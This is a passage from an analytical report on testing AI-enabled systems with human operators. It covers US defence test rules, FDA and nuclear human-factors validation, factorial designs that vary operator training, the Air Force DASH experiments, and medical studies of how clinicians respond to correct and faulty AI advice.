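The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds requirements for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers may examine the AI model on its own, but they must evaluate how it interacts with the rest of the system and with the human-machine team. The Pentagon has therefore settled part of the dispute over standalone testing, which is optional and cannot replace a test with people.

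Every programme's test strategy has to include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming. Testers must also collect evidence on several matters that a standalone test can't measure. One is how well users can predict and interpret the system's behaviour, including outside the conditions it was designed for. In the safeguards example, testers would find out whether inspectors expect the software to do badly on foggy photographs. Another is whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. If the software started boxing every chimney in a new region, testers would check whether the inspectors noticed and what they did.

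Testers also have to evaluate the instructions and resources that users receive. If an inspector misses half-hidden towers because the handbook doesn't mention them, the fault is in the handbook, which is part of what the agency bought.

These are good things to measure. The manual requires test data that allow for spurious or erroneous inputs, which should cause the system to make some mistakes, but it doesn't require seeded errors in the advice. A test of a fairly accurate system could therefore meet every requirement and still produce too few mistakes to measure how operators handle them.

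The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, and does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning. The department says it will extend the rules when test methods for the other types mature. The manual would cover the cooling tower detector but not an assistant that drafts plans in conversation with a staff officer. The general instruction still applies to such an assistant if the Pentagon buys it through the normal acquisition system, so its testers need typical users. They have no specific duty to measure whether those users can predict its behaviour or catch its mistakes, although an assistant that can answer almost anything is probably harder to predict than a detector.

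Neither document explains how to choose the operators or how much training to give them. The Department of Defense instruction calls for "trained operators" and tells testers to confirm their training before the test starts, but it sets no standard for that training. The manual is far stricter about data. It distinguishes four kinds of dataset, forbids overlap between the independent test data and the development data, and keeps the independent data from the developers. It also requires written summaries of each dataset and model. A tester who follows both documents can state exactly where the test images came from but may have no comparable record of the operators who viewed them.

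The Air Force also had no agreed way to measure how well people and systems work together. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that the service had no "standard and repeatable process" for devising and assessing measures of human-system integration, or designing equipment around its users' abilities and limits. The committee recommended that Air Force leaders make such measures a priority from design through to service. The 2024 manual tells programmes to plan an evaluation of teaming but leaves them to choose most of the measures, so two programmes could both comply and produce results that can't be compared.

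### Medical devices and nuclear control rooms

Two civilian regulators in the United States are more specific about operators. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) describes a human factors validation test that the manufacturer runs near the end of development. Intended users work with the final design in realistic conditions and perform the tasks where a mistake could cause serious harm. The manufacturer's own employees should not normally take part. If nurses and patients will both use the device, the manufacturer tests them as separate groups, with at least 15 people in each.

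The guidance also recommends that participants get roughly the training real users will get, or none if most real users will get none. If the manufacturer trains participants, it should leave a gap before the test, because real users forget things between their training and their first patient. Depending on the device, the gap might be an hour or several days.

Fifteen people are enough to find many problems but not to measure how common they are. A mistake that one user in ten would make has about a 79% chance of appearing at least once among 15 participants. If no participant makes the mistake, the true rate could still be as high as 18% (at 95% confidence). The FDA's test is designed to find dangerous errors and their causes, so manufacturers usually need a separate clinical study to show how accurate users are with the device.

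The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews control room designs using NUREG-0711, *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012). The final check is integrated system validation, in which complete operating crews handle normal operations and emergencies in a high-fidelity simulator. Participants should be representative of the plant's future staff in qualifications, experience and other characteristics. Unlike either Pentagon document, the guidance explicitly rules out golden crews by warning against using members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, or crews chosen because they are known to be good.

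Nuclear crews also train until their performance no longer changes much from one trial to the next, whereas the FDA is willing to test people with no training at all. Both regulators are copying the conditions of real use. Reactor operators hold licences and practise regularly in simulators, while a patient may open the box of a home device and start using it.

| | US military operational test | FDA human factors validation | Nuclear integrated system validation |
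|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Typical military users | Intended users, at least 15 from each distinct group | Crews representative of the plant's staff |
| Training before the test | Required, but no amount stated | About what real users will get, which may be none | Enough to make performance stable |
| Main result | Whether a unit with the system can carry out its missions | Errors that could cause serious harm, and their causes | Whether crews can run the plant safely with this control room |

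The civilian rules would not transfer to the military unchanged. A nuclear plant has a fairly stable staff and a training course that changes slowly, but an army may give the same AI system to a specialist headquarters and to a reserve unit that sees it twice a year. The FDA's practice of testing distinct groups separately seems better suited here than averaging results across both.

### How the claim determines the user

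Some systems are designed for users without specialist skills, and a test with experts would not show whether they work for those users. Taking useful ultrasound pictures of the heart normally requires long training, because small changes in the position and angle of the probe change the picture. Caption Guidance, AI software that the FDA authorised in 2020, shows the person holding the probe how to move it and when the picture is good enough. It is meant to let medical staff who are not ultrasound specialists take pictures for a cardiologist to interpret.

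Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices to Acquire Echocardiograms for Limited Diagnostic Use*, tested the algorithm with eight nurses who had never used ultrasound. Each nurse scanned 30 patients with its guidance. Five expert readers judged the images good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in 98.8% of the 240 patients, and the size of the right ventricle in 92.5%.

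Professional sonographers would have been the wrong operators for testing this claim. They can take good pictures without help, so a high score would have been weak evidence that the software can guide a beginner. If the manufacturer had instead claimed that the software makes sonographers faster, it would have needed to test sonographers rather than nurses. The tester can't decide who is typical until someone has written down the system's purpose and intended users.

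The study had 240 patients but only eight nurses, which limits what it can show about nurses in general. If one nurse in five would struggle with the software, a random group of eight has a 17% chance of including none of them. The study supports the claim that guided novices can take adequate pictures, but it doesn't measure how much the guidance contributed, because the nurses did not also scan without it. The guidance presumably contributes a great deal for people who have never held a probe. The readers judged whether pictures were adequate for limited purposes, so the study is no evidence that a guided nurse can replace a sonographer in a full examination.

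### When no typical user exists yet

The main objection to testing with typical users is that a new system has none yet. Nobody has used it in service, the training course is unfinished, and the armed forces may not have decided which units will get it. By the end of the test, the participants will be among the system's most experienced users.

When GAO questioned the year of preparation given to crews testing the Army's scout helicopter, test officials agreed that crews would not get so much training in wartime. But they said these crews had also had to work out tactics for the new sight, which takes longer than learning existing ones. GAO replied that people who had invented the tactics were even less typical. Both were right, because someone has to learn how to use a new system before anyone can teach it. The 18th Airborne Corps is in much the same position with Maven, relative to the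 units that receive it later.

Tests can also lack typical support staff. In the Navy's test of the F/A-18 aircraft, contractors did maintenance and supply work that naval personnel were supposed to take over, using equipment and procedures unlike the fleet's. The Pentagon told GAO that it could not afford a complete maintenance organisation for the test. More than two years after three Marine squadrons started flying the aircraft, field units still relied heavily on contractors because equipment for testing and repairing the electronics had arrived late.

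A second part of the objection is that testing operators at only one level of training can't show why a system failed. In an earlier test of the scout helicopter, in 1984 and 1985, pilots used to older aircraft had little confidence in the crew member operating the new sight. They insisted on seeing the battlefield for themselves, so they rose above the hills that were supposed to hide them and exposed the helicopter to the enemy 60% more often than crews of the older model did. This under-reliance made the new helicopter look easier to shoot down than it needed to be, and a tester who had only the exposure figures could easily have blamed the aircraft.

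Team accuracy has the same ambiguity. The distrustful operator's 77.7% is almost exactly what the well-trained operator would score with an algorithm that was right only 63% of the time. A standalone test of the algorithm would distinguish these two cases, but it would not show whether distrustful operators reject good advice because the course taught them to be suspicious or because the display gives them no reason to believe it. Recording which advice they rejected would help describe the problem, but finding out whether more training would fix it requires a test in which some operators get more training than others.

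Defenders of typical users answer that the buyer needs to know how the system will perform with the force it has. A commander can't send for better-trained analysts halfway through a campaign. If a system fails when its intended users have taken the planned training course, it isn't ready, whatever the cause. The definitions in the Department of Defense instruction support this view. Operational effectiveness is the degree to which "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its missions, so testers are judging the unit. For software, the package under test includes the manuals, the training and the helpdesk. On this view, bad training is a product defect that testing should expose.

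The argument for testing with typical users is convincing when the buyer has to decide whether to field a system now, but less so when the buyer could change the training cheaply. If the Army had ended its 1987 trials after three weeks, it would have learned, correctly, that crews with the planned course found few targets, and it might have rejected a sensor whose crews needed one more class. Instead, it added the class halfway through, which improved the crews' performance but mixed two levels of training in one set of results. It could have given the class to the Apache crews as well and reported the trials before and after it separately. The buyer would then have known how well crews performed with the existing course and how well they might perform with a better one.

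A new military system has no trained operators yet, but testers can partly solve this problem. A new reactor design has none either, so the nuclear regulator expects the applicant to recruit suitable crews and train them before the validation. A military tester could similarly take people from the units due to receive the system, teach them the draft course, and record exactly what it contained. If the course later becomes shorter, or the system goes to a different kind of unit, testers can tell from that record that the result no longer describes the typical user. The instruction lists modified equipment, worse performance and new missions or threats among the reasons for follow-on testing, but not a change in who operates the system or how they learned to use it.

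## The case for varying operator training within the test

A test with typical inspectors can't show whether an extra day of training would have helped, or whether half the course would have been enough, because every inspector had the same training. Testers can answer both questions by varying the training within the test.

### Reasons to train operators differently

When a team does badly, testing a second level of training helps to find the cause. Suppose the agency requires 85% accuracy, and inspectors who took the planned one-day course score 78%. The problem could be the software or the course. If other inspectors take the course, spend another day practising on the software's usual mistakes, and then score 90% on the same photographs, the agency should lengthen the course and keep the software. If they also score 78%, the problem is more likely to be the software, though the extra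 day may have taught the wrong things.

Comparing amounts of training can also save money when a team does well. Each day of training takes up 2,000 working days at an agency with 2,000 inspectors, and the agency pays again to train replacements as staff leave. If inspectors do as well after half a day as after two days, the agency can shorten the course. To find the shortest course that is good enough, testers usually need to compare three or more lengths. They also have to decide beforehand how much accuracy the agency would give up for a shorter course, because a small test can easily miss a real loss.

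Separate results for each kind of operator also let the agency predict what happens when its workforce changes. The invented workforce described earlier averaged 83.0%. If retraining raised the well-trained share from 20% to 50% and cut the over-trusting share from 50% to 20%, the average would rise to 85.1%. A tester could calculate this without another test, or warn a regional office full of distrustful inspectors to expect about 78%, only if the original test had recorded results for each kind of operator and not just the average.

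A software update may help novices and harm experts. For example, a new version might hide every photograph the algorithm considers empty. Novices, who used to tire before the end, might improve from 70% to 78%, while experts, who used to find towers in those photographs, might drop from 92% to 88%. With equal numbers of each, the average would rise from 81% to 83%, and a tester who looked only at the average would approve the update without seeing that the experts had become less accurate.

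Finally, some questions concern a particular group of people. Biosecurity researchers worry that language models could help people with little laboratory experience do dangerous work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, therefore recruited 153 novices. All of them had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 to use the models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together represent the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the core steps, compared with 6.6% of those without. The difference was not statistically significant.

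Novices were the right participants for this question, just as nurses were for the ultrasound software. But only nine people finished the core steps, so the results are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the completion rate to more than a doubling. Everyone also had the same four hours of training, so the results apply to novices with about that much preparation and to the models of mid-2025. They don't show what more practice with the models would have done.

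### Building the test

The simplest suitable design has two levels of training, each tested with and without the system. Statisticians call this a factorial design because it combines every level of one factor with every level of the other.

For the cooling tower software, the agency might recruit 48 inspectors. Half take the planned one-day course, and the other half take that course plus a second day. Each inspector then judges 50 photographs without boxes and 50 with them. Because one group takes the planned course, the test still includes typical users.

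A computer should assign the inspectors to the courses at random. If inspectors volunteered for the second day, the two groups might differ in more than their training. Asiala and McCarthy (2024), in *Individual Differences and Team Qualities to Measure in a Human-AI Teaming Testbed*, cite a finding from research on human teams that professional teams with more conscientious members tended to perform better. Conscientious people may also be more likely to volunteer for extra training, so a tester who used volunteers could mistake an effect of personality for an effect of the course. Random assignment can still produce unequal groups when there are few inspectors, so the tester might first pair inspectors with similar experience and then send one of each pair to each course.

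A tester can give operators another day of training but not another ten years of experience in the job. Comparing novices with experts helps predict how each group will perform, but it can't prove that experience caused any difference between them.

The tester prepares two matched sets of 50 photographs so that no inspector judges the same picture twice. Each set has the same number of towers and a similar mix of weather, distance and terrain. Half the inspectors on each course see the first set with boxes and the second without, and the other half do the reverse. If one set is harder, it lowers the scores with and without the system equally.

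Each set should also contain seeded errors, which the tester can choose from the algorithm's mistakes in its standalone test. If eight of the 50 outputs in each set are wrong, the error rate is close to that of an algorithm that is right 85% of the time, and the 24 inspectors on each course make 192 decisions about wrong advice. The errors should include both boxed smokestacks and unboxed towers.

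Seeding errors is more awkward when the algorithm is very accurate. If it were right 98% of the time, a realistic set of 50 would contain one mistake. A tester who inserted eight would learn more about how inspectors handle mistakes, but the inspectors would probably become more suspicious than they would be in service, as the Sandia experiments suggest. Testers could instead show each inspector only one or two errors and recruit many more inspectors, but this is expensive.

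People also learn during a test. If everyone worked without the system first and with it second, practice would raise the second score and make the system look more helpful than it is. Half of each group should therefore start with the system. The tester should also withhold the right answers until the end and keep the software unchanged, because an update halfway through would combine results from two versions. A short practice session before scoring lets people get used to the screen, but it is also tool training, so both groups should get the same amount and the tester should record it.

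Swapping the order doesn't remove every effect of learning. Inspectors who start with boxes may pick up habits, such as looking beside rivers, that help them later without boxes. The tester can check for this by comparing the unaided scores of inspectors who started with boxes and those who started without them.

### Reading the interaction

The design produces four average scores. For each course, the gain from the system is the average score with the system minus the average score without it. The interaction is the gain after the longer course minus the gain after the shorter one. It measures how much the extra training changes the benefit people get from the system.

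The meaning of the result depends on what the extra day of training taught, as the formula for team accuracy can illustrate. Suppose the algorithm is right 85% of the time. After one day of training, inspectors accept 90% of its correct advice and 75% of its wrong advice, and are right 70% of the time when they decide alone. A second day spent on recognising towers could raise their accuracy when deciding alone to 80% without changing which advice they accept. A second day spent on the algorithm's errors could instead leave that accuracy at 70% but lead them to accept 95% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice.

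| Course | Without system | With system | Gain from system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 70.0% | 85.1% | 15.1 points |
| One day plus tower recognition | 80.0% | 86.3% | 6.3 points |
| One day plus the software's errors | 70.0% | 90.0% | 20.0 points |

The lesson on the software's errors produces a positive interaction of about 5 points because it makes inspectors better at using the system. The lesson in recognising towers produces a negative interaction of about 9 points. Inspectors working alone use their skill on every photograph, but with the system they use that skill only when they reject the advice, which is about 12% of the time here. A ten-point improvement in skill therefore adds only 1.2 points to the team's accuracy.

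If the agency tested the two lessons without the software, it would choose tower recognition, but with the software the other lesson is worth about four times as much. In a real course the effects would be harder to separate, since inspectors who recognise towers better should also notice more of the algorithm's mistakes. Testers should therefore check how often each group accepted the seeded errors, and not rely on the interaction alone to explain what the training changed.

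The size of the interaction also depends on how the tester expresses the gain. Suppose the system raises one group's score from 70% to 85% and another's from 90% to 95%. The first group gains 15 percentage points and the second gains 5, which is a large interaction. But the system halves the errors in both groups, so there is no interaction if the tester measures the share of errors removed. Percentage points are probably better for an agency that cares how many reactors it misses. The tester should choose the measure before seeing the results, to avoid the temptation to pick whichever one looks better.

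### Why operators matter more than decisions

The test with 48 inspectors produces 4,800 decisions, but decisions by the same inspector are not independent. If the tester recruits an unusually careless person, showing that person more photographs measures their carelessness more precisely but does not make the sample of inspectors more representative.

Take J operators who each judge K separate cases. Let q be their average accuracy and s the standard deviation of true accuracy between operators. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the test's average and the true average for all such operators, is:

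standard error = √[s²/J + q(1 − q)/(JK)]

The first term comes from the choice of operators and the second from chance in individual decisions. More cases reduce only the second, while more operators reduce both. With q = 0.85 and s = 0.08:

| Operators | Cases each | Total decisions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 1,200 | 3.4 points |
| 24 | 50 | 1,200 | 1.9 points |
| 6 | 2,000 | 12,000 | 3.3 points |

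Giving six operators ten times as many cases hardly reduces the standard error. A tester who treated the six operators' 1,200 decisions as independent would calculate a standard error of 1.0 point, less than a third of the true figure, and could easily mistake chance differences in who was recruited for an effect of the software.

Interactions are harder to measure than averages, because the tester has to subtract one uncertain gain from another. Suppose the gain from the system varies between inspectors with a standard deviation of 8 points. With 24 inspectors on each course and 50 photographs in each condition, the standard error of the interaction is about 3.3 points. A test that size would detect the 5-point interaction in the example only about a third of the time. To detect it four times out of five, the agency would need about 80 inspectors on each course.

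The formula assumes that no two operators see the same cases. In medical studies with several readers, doctors usually read the same scans, and a batch of unusually hard scans lowers everyone's score. Sharing cases adds a term, c²/K, inside the square root, where c is the standard deviation of difficulty between cases. Adding operators doesn't reduce this term. If c is 0.20 and 24 operators all judge the same 50 cases, the standard error rises from 1.9 to about 3.4 points, no better than with six operators who each judge 200 separate cases.

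Shared cases are less of a problem when the tester only wants to compare two training courses. Hard photographs lower both groups' scores, so most of the effect disappears when the tester subtracts one score from the other. The extra term matters more when the agency wants to know how accurate its inspectors will be on new photographs.

### What US defence guidance asks for

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has a framework on human-systems integration among its testing resources. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) summarises the framework for government teams that test systems during development, before the operational test.

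Training quality is one of the framework's 13 concepts. The framework advises testers to assess training with representative service members rather than engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. Several other concepts cover what good tool training should teach. Testers should find out whether operators can predict what the system will do, whether they know its limits, and whether their trust in it matches its performance in different conditions.

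This advice is useful, but a tester who finds that inspectors don't know the software performs poorly in fog would still need a second group, with different training, to learn whether another hour of teaching would improve their decisions. The framework's recommendation on training does not include that comparison.

Wojton and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon, recommend looking first at the abilities of the person and the machine, because either could be the underlying cause of a team's failure. They count training and experience among the person's abilities, and distinguish knowledge of the mission from knowledge of the machine teammate, which is close to the distinction between domain expertise and tool training. A tester who followed this approach would record both kinds of knowledge as well as years of service.

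They also argue that mission outcomes are not enough to find a team's weaknesses. A mission can succeed even when a person performs poorly, perhaps because the machine compensated or the scenario was easy. Their briefing is mainly about machines that share a goal with people, act on the situation themselves and coordinate with their teammates. By that standard, the cooling tower detector is a tool rather than a teammate, but the advice on training still seems to apply because the detector's results depend heavily on how the inspector responds.

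### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force held three two-week experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). At each event, software teams from several companies and one from the Air Force built AI tools to help battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during combat, with one part of their job. Military crews tried the tools in simulated battles.

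| | Task | Published results for the machines | Published results for people and machines together | Results by experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Work out which actions are possible, permitted and desirable, such as a strike or a resupply | Three times as many valid solutions as people alone, with a similar error rate | Average decision time fell seven-fold | None |
| DASH 2, July | Choose the best available weapon for a target | Recommendations in under ten seconds, 30 times as many options, accuracy similar to people's | None | None |
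| DASH 3, September | Draw up courses of action, meaning plans that may combine aircraft, ships, satellites and cyber operations | 97% of the best tool's plans judged viable and tactically valid, against 48% of human plans | None | None |

The only team result in the table comes from DASH 1. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes a mixed US and Canadian staff who worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, so some of the improvement may reflect practice. Practice alone seems unlikely to make people seven times faster, but its effect can't be separated from the AI's in this design.

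In the Air Force's own account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) adds that the tools required minimal training. A test with two levels of training could check this claim. The operators at DASH 1 worked directly with the developers and helped refine the tools during the event, which gave them an unusual opportunity to learn how the tools worked. An ordinary crew might need more instruction.

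The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the organisers of DASH 2 compared crews with and without the tools, but the published figures measure the tools' output. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. No battle manager could compare 300 options under time pressure, so the benefit depended on how well the tool ranked them and whether the crew could recognise a bad option ranked near the top.

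Only about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid before a possible correction to its algorithm, and the operators were not equally prepared to spot the invalid ones. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) quotes a staff sergeant who felt he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems in the scenario. An operator who knew those systems might well have rejected recommendations that he would have accepted. Splitting the results by experience would have shown whether this happened.

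In Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, reports that AI systems in DASH 3 generated plans in under a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes. The crews were American, Canadian and British. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* quotes him describing how the organisers rotated a mix of junior and senior operators through the experiment.

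Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the operators' normal training and put the operators under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because the event was unclassified, the crews worked with approximations of the data they normally use. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the text so that its software could use them.

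The comparison also pits the best of several tools against human planners in general. Picking the best tool after seeing the results favours the machines. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. The human figure of 48% could also come from senior planners scoring 60% and junior ones 36%, or from everyone scoring about the same. In the first case, the Air Force might want the tool mainly for junior staff, while in the second, everyone might need the tool or more training on this kind of problem.

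More importantly, the 97% measures the AI working alone. The Air Force intends people to make the final decisions, so it needs to know how good the plans are after a crew has chosen or edited them. A lieutenant who took part described some of the AI's output as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation, which suggests she expected to improve it. Her changes might have raised the score or made some good plans worse.

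The experiments have continued in 2026, and the published accounts still have these gaps. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) reports on a May experiment that linked three kinds of tool in one workflow. A captain said his team had taken 50 minutes to an hour to complete one tasking, and could complete five or six with the tools. This is encouraging, but it is one person's account, and the Air Force was still analysing the data. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* covers a later event in which a Space Force member led a mixed crew. The organisers compared runs with and without the companies' tools, but the article gives no figures.

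DASH was meant to develop software quickly and find out what the Air Force should ask companies to build, so it would be unfair to treat it as a failed operational test. It already had junior and senior operators, runs with and without the tools, and a human performance unit collecting data. If the organisers varied which run came first, scored the plans that crews finally chose and reported the results by experience, they would have most of a factorial design at little extra cost. To separate the effect of training from other differences between senior and junior staff, they would also need to give some randomly chosen operators more training with the tools.

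### Cost, scarce operators and small groups

Many test programmes would struggle to do even this. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that programmes often lack the time, money or staff for the testing that AI systems need, partly because the software changes often. Adding a second level of training seems to double what they need.

Varying training within the test need not require more operators, because a factorial design uses each operator's results to estimate more than one effect. If the agency splits its 48 inspectors between two courses, all 48 still contribute to the estimate of how much the system helps on average. The main extra expense is the second day of training for 24 of them. However, the agency would need about 160 inspectors to measure a modest interaction between training and the system.

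Simulators reduce the cost of each session. They also let testers present the same scenario to every crew, which is almost impossible in a live exercise with real aircraft and weather. An experiment like DASH could run at several bases, so operators wouldn't have to leave their units for two weeks. But a simulator may leave out the fatigue, boredom and equipment failures that affect how people use advice in service.

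Some researchers also simulate the operator. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) modelled a ground vehicle crossing a minefield while a drone scans the roads ahead. Either a simulated person or an AI classifies each road as clear or not and chooses the route. The AI is faster, but its performance varies more with the terrain. The researchers varied how the two divided the work and whether one could approve or overrule the other. These changes significantly altered the results even though technical performance stayed the same, and the combined systems' results did not always fall between those of the person alone and the AI alone.

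Such a model can test thousands of combinations and help testers choose a few to try with people. But its simulated operators follow rules that the researchers wrote. One simulated operator, for example, becomes more suspicious after a run of clear roads and relaxes after finding a mine. Testers can use the model to see what would happen if training made operators behave in a certain way, but they need real operators to find out whether the training has that effect.

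Testers could also work in stages, first trying several versions of a course on trainees or reservists in a simulator during development. They could then take the most promising version to a smaller operational test with typical users. This order fits the Pentagon's rules, which require trained operators in an operational test and so leave little room for a deliberately undertrained group. But trainees may respond to a course differently from the people who will eventually take it, so the later test still has to be large enough to detect whether the course works much worse than it did in the simulator.

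When operators are scarce, testing only the shortest and longest courses gives the most information per person. If accuracy rises steadily with training, a test with 48 people split between these two courses measures the rise as precisely as one with 72 people spread evenly over three. If both groups pass, the agency can reasonably expect people with an intermediate amount of training to pass too. But a little training might make people confident in the software before they have learned to spot its mistakes, in which case the middle group would do worst. An agency that plans to use the intermediate course should therefore include it in the test.

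Some specialist forces have so few qualified operators that none of these methods will give a precise answer. With six people in each group and the figures used earlier, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 11 points either way. A tester who finds "no significant difference" in such a test has learned very little, and reporting that result without the margin could persuade a commander that training doesn't matter. A test of this size is still worth running if the likely differences are large. If untrained operators accept nearly every seeded error and trained ones catch most of them, twelve people are probably enough to show the difference. The tester should report all twelve results individually, because one unusual operator can change the average of a group of six by several points.

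## How much results vary with the operator

Giving half the inspectors in a test an extra day of training is worthwhile only if operators' results differ enough to matter. If every inspector got nearly the same result from the cooling tower software, the agency could test it with whichever inspectors were available.

Operators can differ both in how accurate they are with the system and in how much it changes their accuracy. An inspector who improves from 90% to 92% is more accurate than a colleague who improves from 60% to 75%, but the colleague gains more. An agency needs to know operators' accuracy with the system to predict its results in service, and the change in their accuracy to decide who should have the software. Medicine has the most evidence on both, because researchers can ask doctors to read images with and without AI and then check the answers.

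### Radiologists and chest X-rays

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed an experiment in which 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients. Each radiologist read images from 60 patients and estimated, for each patient, the probability of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung or a broken rib. Most saw the AI's probabilities for half of their patients, while 33 radiologists read every image both with and without the AI's probabilities. All of the radiologists saw examples of the AI's output before they started.

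The researchers measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. Averaged over all the findings, AI help reduced one radiologist's error by 1.4 points and increased another's by 1.3, and the others fell in between. Unaided errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points, so the radiologists differed much more in skill than in their response to the AI. The effects were larger when radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, ranging from a 5.6-point reduction in error to an 8.9-point increase.

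Some of that spread is luck. After a statistical correction for luck, the half of the radiologists who benefited most improved by 0.47 points on average, and the other half got worse by 0.36. The average effect was therefore close to zero, and a tester who reported only the average could have concluded that the AI had no effect.

Yu and colleagues then tested whether a hospital could have predicted which radiologists would benefit, using a model based on years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools. Radiologists predicted to benefit more improved by 0.07 points, and the others by 0.09. Both estimates are uncertain enough that experience could still have a modest effect, but the model was of no practical use for choosing who should have the AI.

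Skill didn't predict the benefit either. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same cases, each extra point of unaided error went with about 0.36 points of extra benefit, but when they used separate cases, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Using the same cases can create a false relationship, because a radiologist who is unlucky on the unaided cases looks weak and then seems to improve with the AI when their luck returns to normal. Any study that sorts people by their unaided score and then reports that the weakest gained most may have made this mistake. Studies that sort people by job title avoid it.

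Radiologists who were more accurate without the AI were also more accurate with it. *Beyond AI advice* found the same pattern in five datasets on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. People with low, middling and high unaided accuracy were all more accurate with AI advice, but their ranking mostly stayed the same.

### Experience and skin cancer

An earlier, larger experiment did find a weak link between experience and benefit. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) recruited 302 people from 41 countries, mostly dermatologists, trainee dermatologists and general practitioners. The participants sorted images of skin lesions into seven diagnoses, first alone and then with an AI's probability for each diagnosis. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%.

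Less experienced participants tended to gain more, but the correlation was only −0.18, so experience accounted for about 3% of the variation in gains. The least experienced group changed their first diagnosis in 26% of cases, and the experts in 15%. Experts gained about 13 points on diagnoses they were unsure of and nothing on those they were confident about, which were usually right already. Only 15 participants had more than ten years' experience, so the figures for experts are rough.

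The researchers also gave 155 of the participants faulty advice by altering the AI's probabilities to favour a wrong diagnosis. The median participant had gained 9.5 points with the normal AI and lost 6.3 with the faulty one. Every experience group was vulnerable to the faulty advice, including the experts, who had gained less than beginners from good advice.

### Wrong advice in mammography

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues focused on how radiologists respond to bad advice. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

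| Radiologists | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups scored within three points of each other when the suggestions were right, but the most experienced group scored 26 points higher than the least experienced when the suggestions were wrong. A test without seeded errors would have suggested that experience hardly mattered in reading the mammograms.

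The spread within each group is harder to interpret. Among inexperienced radiologists, the standard deviation with wrong advice was 14 points. But each person saw only 12 wrong suggestions, so chance alone would make equally good readers differ by about 12 points. The difference between the groups seems more reliable. When the AI suggested too high a category, inexperienced radiologists followed it significantly more than the other two groups did.

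How much the operator matters also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the main part of this experiment, the figures in the table imply overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced group and 71% for the very experienced one. If only 5% were wrong, accuracy would be 76.7% and 80.5%, and the gap would fall from about ten points to about four. This estimate assumes people stay equally alert as the AI improves, and the Sandia experiments give some reason to doubt that.

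*Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review from October 2026, warns against applying these percentages directly to hospitals, because the AI was simulated and the researchers set its error rate. Every reading was also AI-assisted, so the experiment can't show how much good advice helped.

A new experiment partly confirms the result. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. Each trainee saw each case once, with either a reasonable or a misleading AI estimate of the cancer risk. Trainees in their first three years chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77.3% of cases with reasonable estimates and 45.3% of cases with misleading ones. Trainees who had finished a placement in breast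 imaging scored 90.7% and 89.3%.

The advanced trainees were therefore far less vulnerable to bad advice than even the very experienced radiologists in the earlier study. One likely reason is that the bad advice was easier to spot. The misleading estimates differed from the reasonable ones by at least 33 percentage points, and when the AI was wrong, the advanced trainees' median confidence in it fell from 5 to 1 on a five-point scale. The early-stage trainees' median fell only from 4 to 3. Subtler errors, or real images instead of written findings, might have misled more of the advanced group.

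### Who gains most in recent studies

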